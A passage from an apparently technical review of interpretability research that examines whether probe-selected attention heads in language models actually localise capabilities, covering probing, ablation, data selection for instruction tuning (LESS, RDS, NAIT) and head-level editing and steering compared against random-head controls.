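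In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) studied a case where the model gets the answer wrong. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. When asked directly, the small model Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose the right person in only 25% of the "promise" sentences, while the best probe on its activations reached 90%. Steering along the probe's direction flipped no answers in the intended direction at any strength. Lu and colleagues then replaced the whole activation at three words with the one from another sentence. This worked best ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. Activations from sentences the model had got right corrected its errors 37 percentage points more often than those from sentences it had got wrong.

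The probe had probably learned to recognise verbs like "promised", rather than finding a copy of the information that the model doesn't use. Making "promised" more prominent would not necessarily change who leaves. The benchmark has 48 sentences in three languages, and all eight German "promise" sentences have the same main verb. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs missing from the training data, accuracy on "promise" sentences dropped by at least 30 points in six of their seven models, including this one. Only the largest model, Qwen3-14B, passed the test with new verbs, and the steering experiment did not include it. In the two models without instruction tuning that they examined in this way, the best layers for probing and for pasting roughly coincided.

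Models do sometimes use the information that a probe can decode. Li and colleagues made models more truthful by choosing heads with probes and steering them along directions derived from true and false answers. Taken together, these studies show that a probe's accuracy alone can't establish whether a component uses the information, so each case needs its own experiment on the model.

### The best evidence for probes

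Ma and colleagues ran such experiments in six models and on several kinds of reasoning. Their eight labels cover four simpler functions (retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding and syntactic understanding) and four higher ones (mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making). In a problem about a newspaper subscription, finding the normal price of $80 in the question is retrieval, and working out that a 45% discount saves $36 is calculation. Both answers are sums of money in the same problem, so a probe can't separate these two steps by topic or by the presence of digits. This is an advantage over using a separate dataset for each capability.

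The probe itself is open to criticism for its size. For every step, Ma and colleagues took each head's output at up to five important words in the model's answer, averaged it, and joined it to the average output of all the heads in the same layer. They compressed the result to 64 numbers per head. A neural network with 512 hidden units then predicted the label from all the heads at once. For Llama-3.1-8B, this network has 65,536 inputs and more than 33 million weights, but the dataset has only 3,402 different steps. The probe's accuracy on the test set was 84%, and it ranged from 75% to 85% across the six models. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, large neural-network probes were the least selective kind, and dropout, which Ma and colleagues also use, did not reliably help.

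To score the heads, they multiplied each input by its effect on the probe's output for a label:

$$I_j^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_j} \cdot x_j\right]$$

Here $x_j$ is the input from head $j$ and $\hat{y}_c$ is the *probe's* score for label $c$. The formula doesn't include the language model's answer, so a high score for a head shows only that the probe relies on that head. Because the input includes the layer's average, a head can also score highly because of information carried by other heads in the layer.

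The choice of words also affects which heads rank highest. When Ma and colleagues suppressed the 30 highest-ranked heads for retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B, 46% of its retrieval answers stayed close to the original. When the ranking used only the first token of each answer, 84% stayed close, so that ranking had missed most of the heads that matter.

None of this undermines the suppression experiments, which test the heads regardless of how the researchers found them. The next table gives the percentage of answers that stayed close to the original after Ma and colleagues suppressed either the chosen heads or the same number of random heads.

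| Model | Retrieval, random heads | Retrieval, chosen heads | Logic, random heads | Logic, chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 8 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86 | 17 | 77 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75 | 38 | 20 | 22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85 | 65 | 75 | 39 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 79 | 22 | 42 | 27 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 69 | 15 | 30 | 0 |

For retrieval, the chosen heads matter more than random heads in every model, usually by a wide margin. There would be no difference if the probe had found only copies of information that the model doesn't use. Two studies report similar results after applying the same method to models that process images as well as text. In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025), the difference from random heads was statistically significant in nearly all cases. *Attention in Space* (2026) also found a difference for spatial reasoning.

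In some cases, removing the chosen heads did no more harm than removing random ones. Removing random heads did slightly more harm to logic in Qwen3-8B and to recall in Yi-1.5-6B, while the harm to calculation in Yi-1.5-6B was the same either way. In Llama-3.2-3B, 80% of calculation answers stayed close after the chosen heads were removed, compared with 70% after random heads were removed.

Some of the weak results on calculation may come from the measure, which counts an answer as unchanged if its wording or meaning is similar enough to the original. Two sentences that differ only in a number can be very similar. With COMET, a second measure of similarity in meaning that the paper uses, the result for Llama-3.2-3B reverses, and suppressing the chosen heads does slightly more harm than suppressing random ones. The effect is clearer when exact answers are scored. On 100 GSM8K problems, suppressing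 the calculation heads lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 64 to 34 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 82 to 38. Ma and colleagues give no figure for random heads in this test, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from losing these particular heads.

### Whether each set serves one function

A head could matter to the model and still have the wrong label. Ma and colleagues' test of the retrieval and recall heads showed that the two functions overlap in Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen3-8B gave a cleaner result:

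| Model | Heads suppressed | Retrieval answers that stayed close (%) | Recall answers that stayed close (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 85 | 84 |
| | Retrieval | 8 | 33 |
| | Recall | 75 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75 | 54 |
| | Retrieval | 38 | 58 |
| | Recall | 71 | 30 |

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads matters for its own function and hardly at all for the other. The overlap in Llama-3.1-8B may arise because recalling a fact starts with finding the subject in the question. For example, one of the recall steps is to answer what a surfer needs to catch a wave, and a model that can't pick out "surfer" can't look up the answer.

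Another experiment fits this explanation. Ma and colleagues suppressed the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B throughout a chain of steps, so that early errors carried over into later ones. Accuracy on the later steps fell to zero for calculation, inference, logic and decisions. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which simple functions support complex ones. One would also expect this result if the 118 retrieval heads included some of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in the same model, because losing those heads damages nearly everything. Repeating the experiment without suppressing the universal heads would distinguish between the two explanations.

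The steering results are even less specific. On GSM8K, steering the heads for semantic understanding and steering the calculation heads gave scores within one problem of each other in every model. Ma and colleagues conclude that the functions work together, and point to cases where the model calculated correctly but had misunderstood the question. The gains were at most two problems in 100, which is too small to show that calculation heads have any special connection with calculation. The gains in retrieval were larger, but there was no comparison with steering random heads.

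### Probes as a way to make a shortlist

Probing takes little compute, because a single run over the data records the output of every head and the probes then train on those records. Ablating only the 59 heads that Ma and colleagues found for calculation, out of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, would save about 94% of the ablations in a one-by-one search. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) screens the heads with probes first and then ablates the selected group, with a control that accounts for the layers the heads come from, because some layers affect the output more than others.

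However, a shortlist can leave out the most important heads. L16H21 and L15H13, which fetch the numbers in arithmetic problems, would fetch them whether the solution that follows is right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues' correctness probes could easily rank these heads low, even though removing the pair lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 35 points. Ma and colleagues' labels mark the kind of step, so they suit these heads better. Removing the 59 calculation heads they found left the model with a score of 38 on GSM8K, and removing the five that Bair and colleagues found by ablation left it with almost the same score. The tests were not identical, but if the 59 include the two number-fetching heads, most of the other 57 may contribute little.

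For that reason, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) first ranks heads by how much damage removing them causes, and then uses probes to discard any that respond to text with the right vocabulary but none of the relevant data. The probes have a narrower use here, which is to test what a head responds to after ablation has already shown that the head matters. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists probing among the methods for localisation, but it defines localisation as identifying the causal components behind a behaviour, so probing can only be part of such a method.

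The ablations also need care. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows how an easy programming mistake can invalidate them. In many implementations, the obvious place to zero a head's output is just after the model mixes the outputs of all the heads in the layer, but zeroing there removes a slice of the mixture instead of the head. On a copying task, across 144 heads, the faulty and correct methods gave almost uncorrelated results and had no top-five heads in common. The paper also compares the chosen heads with 1,000 matched random sets, whereas Ma and colleagues report a single figure for random heads in each case, without error bars. A random set of 118 heads from Llama-3.1-8B has a 31% chance of including at least one of the model's three universal heads, so one unlucky draw could make random heads look far more important than they usually are.

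## Do the heads account for the gains from data selection?

Zhao and colleagues treat data selection as the test of their map of heads, and the models they tuned on the selected data scored higher. But when they ran the procedure without the heads, on one model and one benchmark, it kept about two-thirds of its lead over the closest comparable method.

### Comparing examples by gradient or by final state

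The task, targeted instruction tuning, comes from *LESS* (2024), by Xia, Malladi and colleagues. A developer has a few examples of a skill and a large general collection of requests with good responses, and wants to find the part of the collection that will improve the skill most. The tests here are MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The examples of the skill are the worked examples already included in the test prompts, five for each MMLU subject and three for each BBH task. The collection has about 270,000 examples, with no obvious matches for the tests.

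LESS is also the name of their method, which compares gradients. Take a candidate example $z$ and a target example $z'$. A small training step on $z$ changes the model's error $\ell$ on $z'$ by roughly

$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and the gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the effect of each weight on the error. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the candidate should reduce the error on the target too. Xia and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the gradients instead of their product, because short responses tend to have large gradients and would otherwise fill the selection. The method is expensive. It starts with a warm-up, a brief round of tuning on a random 5% of the collection, and computing the gradients then takes 48 hours on one high-end GPU.

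Representation-based data selection (RDS), which needs less computation, replaces the gradient with the residual stream at the last token of the final layer. Two examples count as similar if the model ends up in a similar state after reading them. But this state often reflects the language or topic of a text more than the kind of task. Given a Bengali question about a passage, RDS chose Bengali examples of hate-speech detection, while LESS chose an English question about a passage. RDS is the natural comparison for Zhao and colleagues' method, which also compares internal states and differs mainly in where it takes them from.

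### From college physics to a training set

For college physics, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a candidate's score is its cosine similarity to the subject's worked examples, measured on the joined outputs of the 16 mathematical and 16 scientific heads. The candidate is scored in the same way for each of the other 56 subjects and goes to the subject where it scores highest. Each subject then keeps its highest-scoring candidates up to an equal quota, about 237 examples when selecting 5% of the collection. If a subject has too few candidates, it fills its quota with those for which it ranked second, then third, and so on. Cosines from different heads may not be on the same scale, so without quotas, a subject whose heads produce similar outputs for every example could receive a large share of the data.

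The choice of heads varies less than the number of subjects suggests. For 24 of the 57 subjects, including philosophy, marketing and formal logic, the vector comes only from the 16 "commonsense" heads, which were identified by probing with TruthfulQA. The vectors for philosophy and marketing therefore differ only because of their worked examples.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after tuning on 5% of the collection. BM25 is an old search method that matches words.

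| Selection method | LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | LLaMA2-7B, BBH | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 38.9 | 64.4 | 61.9 |
| BM25 | 47.6 | 39.8 | 64.4 | 64.7 |
| RDS | 45.0 | 36.7 | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 66.2 |
| Selected heads | 51.2 | 43.0 | 65.9 | 70.2 |

Selecting data with the heads gives the highest score in every column. The most impressive result is the 4-point lead over LESS on BBH with Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 37 questions if the test had the 920 questions Xia and colleagues used. The 6.2-point lead over RDS on MMLU with LLaMA2-7B is larger but less impressive, because RDS did worse there than random selection.

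Xia and colleagues report that LLaMA2-7B scored 51.6 on MMLU and 43.2 on BBH when tuned on the whole collection, so the selected 5% did about as well as the full set. LESS reached 51.3 on MMLU when the warm-up used 25% of the collection instead of 5%. Zhao and colleagues do not report how the models scored before tuning, so it is unclear how much any of this tuning improved them.

### Taking the heads out

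Zhao and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, but only for LLaMA2-7B on MMLU. In the version without heads, they compared candidates by the final-layer state at the last token, the same kind of state that RDS uses. The bottom row repeats the result for random selection for reference.

| Version | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.0 | 49.3 | 58.8 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
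| Final-layer state instead of heads | 38.9 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 49.3 |
| One capability per subject | 37.1 | 46.0 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Probe scores instead of similarity | 37.4 | 44.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 46.9 |
| Random selection | 36.8 | 43.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 | 46.5 |

The full method scores 6.2 points higher than RDS. At most 1.9 of those points depend on the heads, because the version without them still beats RDS by 4.3. Those 4.3 points must come from other differences between the two experiments. One candidate is the equal quotas, which the RDS experiment did not use. Another is differences in training or testing, since Zhao and colleagues copied the RDS score from the LESS paper instead of running RDS themselves. The heads account for a larger share of the gain over random selection, 1.9 of 4.7 points. The method also needs them to beat LESS, because the version without them scores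 0.9 points below it.

The breakdown by subject does not fit the idea of capability heads very well. In science and mathematics, where selection relies mostly on the heads for mathematical and scientific reasoning, leaving them out lowered the score by 0.1 points. The largest loss, 3.7 points, was in the humanities, where selection for most subjects relies on heads from TruthfulQA.

Selecting candidates by the probes' scores alone, without comparing the candidates to the worked examples, barely beat random selection. One would expect this of probes that learned to tell right answers from wrong ones within a subject. The information useful for selection must therefore be in some other part of the heads' outputs, and high probe accuracy gives no particular reason to expect it there.

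The result for "one capability per subject" is harder to interpret. This version changes the heads for only 17 of the 57 subjects (college physics, for example, keeps its scientific heads but loses its mathematical ones), yet the average fell by 2.3 points, to slightly below the version with no heads. Perhaps the combination of heads matters a great deal, or scores move by a point or two whenever the training data changes. In the latter case, the 1.9 points attributed to the heads may not mean much either.

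Repeated runs would settle this, but Zhao and colleagues give a single figure for each setting. Over three runs by Xia and colleagues, the standard deviation on MMLU was 0.5 points for LESS and for random selection, and 1.0 for RDS. If Zhao and colleagues' runs varied similarly, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.4 points. The 1.9-point difference could then be anything from a fairly clear effect to ordinary variation between runs.

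The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is weaker. Its MMLU score varied between 64.7 and 65.9 as the selected share of the collection rose from 1% to 20%, a wider range than its 0.8-point lead over LESS. Replacing the hand-made assignment of subjects to capabilities with Gemini's lowered the score to 65.4. Zhao and colleagues also tuned this model with their own settings, training only the weights that produce the heads' "keys", which help to decide where a head attends. If the baselines used other settings, some of the lead may come from that difference. They did not test a version without heads on BBH, so it is unclear how much of the largest gain in the paper depends on the heads.

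### Sixteen heads or thirty-two

The obvious control is to repeat the selection with 16 random heads per capability, but Zhao and colleagues report no such run, nor one with all the heads. Their closest test varied the number of heads per capability. Scores generally rose up to 16 heads and fell markedly at 32.

If the choice of heads did not matter, adding more should not hurt, so the fall is some evidence for the selection. The paper's explanation is that the larger sets overlap more, which would blur the differences between subjects and make the selected data less varied. But the share of heads common to three capabilities rose only from 3% to 8%, which seems a small change to cause a marked fall.

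The arithmetic of joined vectors suggests another cause. Let $c_h$ and $t_h$ be the outputs of head $h$ on the candidate and on the worked examples, let $s_h$ be the cosine between them, and let $c$ and $t$ be the full joined vectors. The overall similarity is then

$$s = \sum_h \frac{\lVert c_h \rVert \, \lVert t_h \rVert}{\lVert c \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}\; s_h$$

A head whose outputs are three times as long as another's counts nine times as much in the comparison, however accurate its probe is. Zhao and colleagues do not mention rescaling the heads' outputs before joining them. A few heads with long outputs among the extra 16 could therefore have dominated the comparison, and a few of the original 16 may dominate it already. Rescaling every head's outputs to the same length would be an easy way to check.

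The main results also use 16 heads, the number that did best in this comparison. If the comparison used the same test questions as the main results, choosing the best number will have slightly inflated the method's scores.

### Similar gains without choosing heads

Other groups have improved on final-layer similarity by a point or more without locating any capability. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method they call RDS+, which averages the final-layer states over all the tokens in an example, with more weight on later ones, instead of taking only the last token. They also selected data in rounds, picking the nearest remaining candidate for each target example in turn, so that a few targets would not determine most of the selection. With LLaMA2-7B, RDS+ averaged 46.4 across seven tests, compared with 44.2 for LESS and 42.2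 for a balanced random selection. On MMLU alone, RDS+ and LESS scored almost the same. The version of RDS that Zhao and colleagues beat was evidently weak, and a method can outperform LESS without using heads.

*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct alternative to the heads. They found that final-layer states are highly redundant for data selection. When they reduced every number in the candidates' vectors to its sign, the model tuned on the selected data scored 87.7% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% with the full vectors. They then tried two remedies on a 16-billion-parameter model, with a collection of two million examples and five runs per setting.

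One remedy compresses the states of several late layers with random matrices and joins the results into a vector of the original length. It beat RDS+ by an average of 0.7 points across four benchmarks when both selected 70,000 examples, and by 1.0 when both selected 100,000. The other remedy, whitening, uses only the final layer but rescales its states so that a few directions don't dominate the comparison. It beat RDS+ by 1.4 and 1.6 points. The models and data differed from those used to test the heads, so one cannot simply subtract these gains from the heads' 1.9 points. But joining the outputs of heads from several layers would bring some of the same benefits whichever heads they were. To separate this effect from that of choosing particular heads, a control should draw its random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

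### When similarity predicts results

All these methods are based on the assumption that data closer to the target is better for training. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this by sorting a collection into ten groups, from nearest to farthest, and tuning LLaMA2-7B on 500 examples from each group. They ran the test once with each of three distance measures: the gradients of LESS, RDS+ and a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors.

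Gradients were the only measure by which nearer groups consistently gave the tuned model a lower error on the target examples. With RDS+ the relationship was weak or absent, and on BBH the farthest group gave the lowest error. Distance was a less reliable predictor of test scores, even with gradients, and became less reliable still with newer models. In four of the five tasks, the group nearest by the embedding model gave a better test score than the group nearest by gradients, despite a much higher error on the target examples.

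Nayak and colleagues did not test head outputs. Heads could behave more like gradients than like RDS+, and this experiment would be a good way to find out because it tests for a trend across ten groups instead of comparing only two scores.

They also separated the similarity measure from the selection rule. The original LESS scores each candidate by its similarity to its best-matching target and takes the highest scorers overall. With the gradients unchanged, this rule did consistently worse than the other rules on three of the five tasks, and selecting in rounds worked best for small selections. Zhao and colleagues compare a method with equal quotas to a version of LESS without them, so their 1.0-point lead over LESS on MMLU could come from the quotas alone.

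The rankings also depend on the collection. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a newer one, RDS+ and the embedding model often matched or beat LESS on three of the five tasks, and no selection rule was consistently best. Random subsets often did as well as selected ones, especially when the subsets were large. On a harder version of MMLU, the untuned Qwen3-4B scored higher than the tuned versions. Nayak and colleagues left the ordinary MMLU out of their main experiments because models have largely saturated it. That is a reason to give the 0.8-point difference on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B less weight than the 4-point difference on BBH.

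### Selecting by neurons

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, start from nearly the same idea as Zhao and colleagues, that an example improves a capability if it activates the model the way the capability does. Their method, NAIT, uses the neurons in every layer instead of choosing particular components. It records their activations on examples of the target task and, for each layer, finds the main direction in which they change from the first token to the last. A candidate example's score is the sum of its activations along these directions.

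NAIT selected a tenth of a collection of 52,000 examples for tuning LLaMA2-7B. When the selection targeted MMLU, the tuned model scored 47.8, compared with 48.1 for LESS, 47.1 for random selection and 45.6 for final-layer similarity. The tenth with the lowest NAIT scores gave far worse results than a random tenth, so the activations do contain something relevant to training.

The selected data may have little to do with particular capabilities. The selections for different capabilities overlapped by 59%. Scores on GSM8K were 16.0 with data selected for mathematics, 15.7 with data selected for MMLU, 16.5 with data selected for all the capabilities together, and 14.1 with random data. Chen and colleagues conclude that a core of generally useful examples, rich in logical reasoning and programming, helps with almost everything. The same could be true of data selected using the heads. Zhao and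 colleagues tuned one model on the combined selection for all subjects, so their results can't show whether data selected using mathematical heads is good for mathematics in particular or good in general.

NAIT also did less well in a separate test. *Support or Magnitude?* (Le, 2026) compared six selection methods on three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and ranked them on five benchmarks. NAIT had an average rank of 3.4, behind random selection at 2.7. Le's own best method, at 2.3, estimates how much each internal channel contributes to the model's predictions on an example and favours examples that draw on many channels. A variant that uses the same estimates but favours examples with strong contributions tied with random selection. On the smallest model, the best method and this variant shared 25% of their examples, slightly less than the 30% expected from two random selections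 of that size. Le's models are small and ranks don't show the size of the differences, but two reasonable summaries of the same internal signals can evidently lead to quite different selections of data.

### What a better score can show about the heads

If repeated runs confirmed the 1.9 points and random heads from the same layers did worse, the chosen heads would be better for measuring how similar two texts are. This would be good evidence that information about the kind of task can be decoded from those heads, but not that the model relies on that information when it solves a physics problem.

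The model used to select training data can be separate from the model trained on it. Ivison and colleagues also selected data for LLaMA2-7B with GTR, a small embedding model. From a collection of 5.8 million examples, GTR's selections gave an average of 46.4, compared with 41.1 for balanced random selection. This result is not evidence that LLaMA2-7B's capabilities are located in GTR. Similarly, Xia and colleagues report using gradients from Pythia-14M, a model with only 14 million parameters, to select useful data for much larger models, even though Pythia-14M could not solve the tasks itself.

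Swapping the heads would be more informative than another comparison with LESS. Researchers could select data for college physics twice, once with the heads for mathematics and science and once with those for reading and professional expertise, keeping the quotas and everything else the same. They could then do the same for law and tune a separate model on each selection. If the heads correspond to capabilities in a way that matters for training, physics should gain more from the first set of heads and law from the second. If both sets work equally well for both subjects, the heads are just a convenient source of a general description of the text.

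## Are localised heads better places to change a model than random heads?

Data selection uses the heads only to compare texts. Changing the heads is a more direct test of localisation, because changing the right heads should work better than changing random ones. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) steered a model towards truthful answers. When they calculated the change with a simple formula, they got far better results at 16 heads chosen by probes than at 16 random heads. But when they optimised the change instead, random heads often did just as well.

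### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Doubts about using localisation to guide changes began with research on facts. Researchers had looked for the place where a model stores a fact with a method called causal tracing. Given the start of a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The experimenter then pastes back the original activations of a few neighbouring layers at one position, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

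$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

Results like these guided ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward block. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, an edit should work best there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better in layers with a stronger tracing effect, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

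Editing success varied little, however. ROME achieved an average of 99% of the largest possible change in layer 6 and more than 96% in every other tested layer except the last. The failures in the last layer probably account for much of the variation attributed to the choice of layer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a good editing method works almost anywhere than that tracing points to the wrong place. Hase and colleagues did find a relationship between tracing results and editing success when they made the editing problem resemble tracing, by keeping the noise and training the model to recover the true answer. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

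The relationship also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were almost always the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. These figures compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer, so the two sets of results are compatible.

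Research on making models forget things has raised the same problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of that research, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model removed knowledge just as effectively as changing the regions that supposedly held it. But nobody knows which weights hold the knowledge, so the localisation method may have picked the wrong ones. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this uncertainty with a test model in which the researchers decide where the knowledge will go before training the model on it. Planting a capability as broad as mathematical reasoning this way would be much harder.

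### Simple steering and optimised edits

Wang and Veitch repeated inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, steering the 16 of its 1,024 heads whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. As a control, they steered 16 random sets of 16 heads at a range of strengths. Steering the heads chosen by probes produced a much better combined score for truthfulness and informativeness than steering random heads (p ≈ 0.00000002). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

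This comparison is biased towards the chosen heads, because the shift is computed from the same activations as the probe. At a head where the probe does no better than guessing, the average outputs for true and false answers hardly differ, so the direction from one to the other is mostly noise. Poor results at such a head may come from the direction of the shift rather than the choice of head.

A fairer comparison would use the best possible edit at each location. To approximate it, Wang and Veitch trained the edit on about 6,560 pairs of a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$. Training minimises

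$$\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the edited model gives an answer and $\pi_0$ is the original model's. The expression reaches zero when the edit has moved the model's preference towards the truthful answer by a fixed margin, $1/(2\tau)$. Going past the margin increases the loss again, which discourages larger changes than necessary.

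The edit itself adds a vector to the residual stream after a layer's attention heads:

$$\Delta r = (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h\, b_h$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen heads in that layer, and $b_h$ is a vector of 128 trained numbers that is in effect added to head $h$'s output. The vector $o$ joins the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $a$ is a trained vector of the same length. The product of $a$ and $o$ sets the strength of the edit separately for each token. The edit is called a rank-one update because, within a layer, it always adds a multiple of the same vector. Simple steering instead uses a fixed strength and a calculated direction.

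When $S$ included every head, the trained model was nearly perfect on truthfulness and informativeness combined. Editing only the 16 heads chosen by probes worked almost as well. But the 16 random sets, which had seemed useless with simple steering, often did just as well, so the result for the probe-chosen heads is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them.

Li and colleagues found that shifting every head worked worse than shifting only the best ones, which is an argument for localisation. Wang and Veitch's result for all the heads also weakens that argument. Their trained edit can use every head without any loss, which suggests that the problem in Li and colleagues' experiment was the calculated shift.

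The chosen heads' only remaining advantage was slightly better scores on multiple-choice questions. These scores compare the probabilities the model gives to answers from the dataset, instead of judging what it writes. The probes learned to do something similar. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write something else, because both probabilities may be low.

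Editing sixteen heads might be too large a change to test localisation, since a large enough edit could produce almost any behaviour. Wang and Veitch therefore edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as editing every head, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Someone who had tested only one of these five might have concluded that truthfulness was located in that head.

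The other 19 heads did not match the full edit, though, so location does matter when the edit is confined to a single head. The probes don't identify the heads where it works. If the same share of heads worked throughout the model, there would be about 200 such heads, but with a sample of 24 the true share could be from about 7% to 42%.

### Why an edit can work at almost any head

All heads add their output to the same residual stream, and later layers receive only the total, so a given vector affects them the same way whether it came from a "truthfulness head" or another head. If pushing the stream in some direction $u$ makes the model more truthful, any head that can write partly in that direction is a possible place for the edit, whatever it normally does. This is why Head G in the toy model was useful.

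A rough calculation shows how easy this is. In Alpaca-7B the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and $W_h$ lets one head write in 128 of them. If those 128 were random with respect to $u$, the part of $u$ that the head could reproduce would have a length of about

$$\sqrt{128/4096} \approx 0.18$$

compared with 1 for the whole of $u$. To push the stream the full distance along $u$, the head would have to write a vector about 5.7 times as long, most of which would point elsewhere and might disturb the model. Sixteen heads can write in up to 2,048 dimensions between them, and the vector then needs to be only 1.4 times as long. Real heads don't point in random directions, but the calculation fits the finding that 16 random heads were usually enough and one was enough only sometimes. Training also helps, because it can find a version of the vector whose unwanted part does little harm.

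The edit is also only partly local. Wang and Veitch restrict $b$ to the chosen heads, but $a$ can read the output of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head can therefore use information from other heads in the layer, possibly including one that the probes would have picked. With one chosen head, the edit has 128 trained numbers for writing and 4,096 for reading. Wang and Veitch mention that the edit could use a constant strength instead of one that depends on $a$. This would be a stricter test of whether the random head itself is a good place to edit.

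Fine-tuning often works even when the weights to train are chosen at random. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) trained randomly chosen individual weights in three models from Meta's OPT series. In the largest, with 13 billion parameters, training 0.001% of the weights gave an average score of 75.2 on 11 tasks. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small add-on to the weights, scored 75.9 but trained about 50 times as many parameters.

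Earlier research had usually treated random weights as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang found that training random weights required a much higher learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With very few weights, the best rate was as high as 0.1, a rate at which other methods failed. Wang and Veitch used a rate 20 times higher for a single head than for all the heads. A random-head control can therefore fail just because the researchers chose a learning rate to suit a different setup.

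### Tuning the chosen heads

Yin and colleagues found a clearer advantage for localised heads over random ones, though its size varies by task. Their method, LoFiT, trains one constant vector for each selected head. The table below gives averages over three models, in per cent. The answers to MQuAKE's questions depend on an imagined change to a fact, and CLUTRR's questions are about family relationships.

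| Task | Untuned | Random heads | Probe-chosen heads | LoFiT's own heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 29.7 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| MQuAKE | 22.5 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| CLUTRR | 63.2 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 88.7 |

Probe-chosen heads scored between 4 and 5 points higher than random heads on the first two tasks and about 2 points lower on the third. The TruthfulQA result agrees with that of Wang and Veitch, who also found an advantage on multiple choice. But about three-quarters of the TruthfulQA gap comes from Llama 2-7B, where random heads scored 46.6% and probe-chosen heads 57.1%. The gap was about 2 points in the other two models, so the random heads in Llama 2-7B may have been an unlucky draw.

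Swapping heads between tasks gives better evidence for localisation. When Yin and colleagues trained models for TruthfulQA at heads selected for another task, accuracy fell by up to 10 points, and in one model it was lower than with random heads. Results on MQuAKE were also best with its own heads, while results on CLUTRR were about as good with any heads. If the selected heads were generally easy to tune, they would have worked for every task. The choice of layers does not seem to explain the benefit either, because Yin and colleagues got worse results when they took random heads mostly from the important layers than when they took them from any layer.

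LoFiT selects its own heads by how much training changes their scaling factors, not by whether they contain information about the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ALPS*, took this idea further. They fine-tuned a model on a task, measured how far each head's weights had moved, and then started again from the original model, training only the 10% of heads that had moved most. The feed-forward blocks apparently trained in every version, including the one that trained no heads. These are average scores on eight tests of general ability, mathematics and code:

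| Heads trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.3 | 49.8 |
| All | 26.5 | 39.0 | 51.2 |
| Random 10% | 27.3 | 39.7 | 50.4 |
| The 10% that moved most | 29.3 | 40.7 | 52.4 |

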